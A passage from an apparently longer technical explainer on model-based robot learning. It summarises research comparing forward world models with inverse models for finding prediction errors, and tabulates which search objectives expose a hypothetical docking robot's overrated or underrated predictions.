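Inferring an action can be easier than predicting a whole scene because an action usually changes only a small part of the scene. The inverse model learns to use only the features that reveal the action. Liu and colleagues analyse a simple linear case in which both models learn from the same recordings. If a state has 20 numbers, four of which reveal the action, and an action has two numbers, then with 100 recordings and equal noise the world model's squared error is at least 32 times the inverse model's.

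Experiments on six simulated robot-arm tasks started with 200 recorded runs and compared methods of choosing additional training data. The average prediction error was 23.5 when the data was chosen by the model's uncertainty and 19.5 with the full method. It was 21.2 when the inverse model used all features, so the comparison itself accounts for a little more than half of the gain. The paper reports that the world model needed half as much data across nine tasks, including three in a simple grid world.

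Policies refined in the improved models also did better, by about 22% on a task with new objects and interactions. The method took about 40 hours of processor time per robot task, compared with 36 for the alternatives. It still needs real outcomes to correct the errors it finds. All the tests were in simulation.

This method should be good at finding the error in C for the docking robot. If the videos show robots driving along the side corridor, the generator can propose a state inside it, and the inverse model can infer the command to drive forward. The world model then predicts that the robot will stay outside, which is a large mismatch with the proposed state.

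The method would probably miss B. The videos show that a robot stops at a door frame, so the generator proposes a stationary robot. Because the robot doesn't move, the inverse model is likely to infer a command to stop. The world model correctly predicts that a robot given this command stays still, so the method finds no error. Liu and colleagues assume in their analysis that the robot's movement depends only on its previous state and its command, which isn't true in a collision.

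The method might find D if the videos include falls, but the robot would then execute the action with the largest mismatch and, outside a simulator, fall down the stairs. The method also compares only actions from the current state, whereas Plan2Explore plans a route to a distant error.

### Which objective reaches which error

The table applies each objective to the robot's three wrong predictions.

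| Search objective | What it needs | B: overrated, and the planner picks it | D: overrated, but the planner prefers another plan | C: underrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted value | One trial per selected plan | Yes | Only if the options or predictions change | No |
| Largest overestimate | A trial for every candidate | Yes | Yes | No |
| Largest reversal between two plans | A trial for every candidate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
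| Prediction error near ordinary behaviour | Many trials and a model of ordinary behaviour | If ordinary behaviour comes close | If ordinary behaviour comes close | If ordinary behaviour comes close |
| Disagreement | Several models, and a trial per selected plan | If the models don't share the error | If the models don't share the error | If the models don't share the error |
| Predicted value for many goals | A list of goals, and a trial per selected plan | Yes | If one of the goals leads there | Rarely |
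| Reward-free exploration | A small or simply structured environment and a very large number of trials | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conservative training | Recordings, but no new trials | Lowers the prediction without testing it | Only if the search in training goes there | No, and it may create more such errors |
| Forward and inverse comparison | Videos, an inverse model and a trial per selected action | Probably not | If the videos show falls | If the videos show the route |
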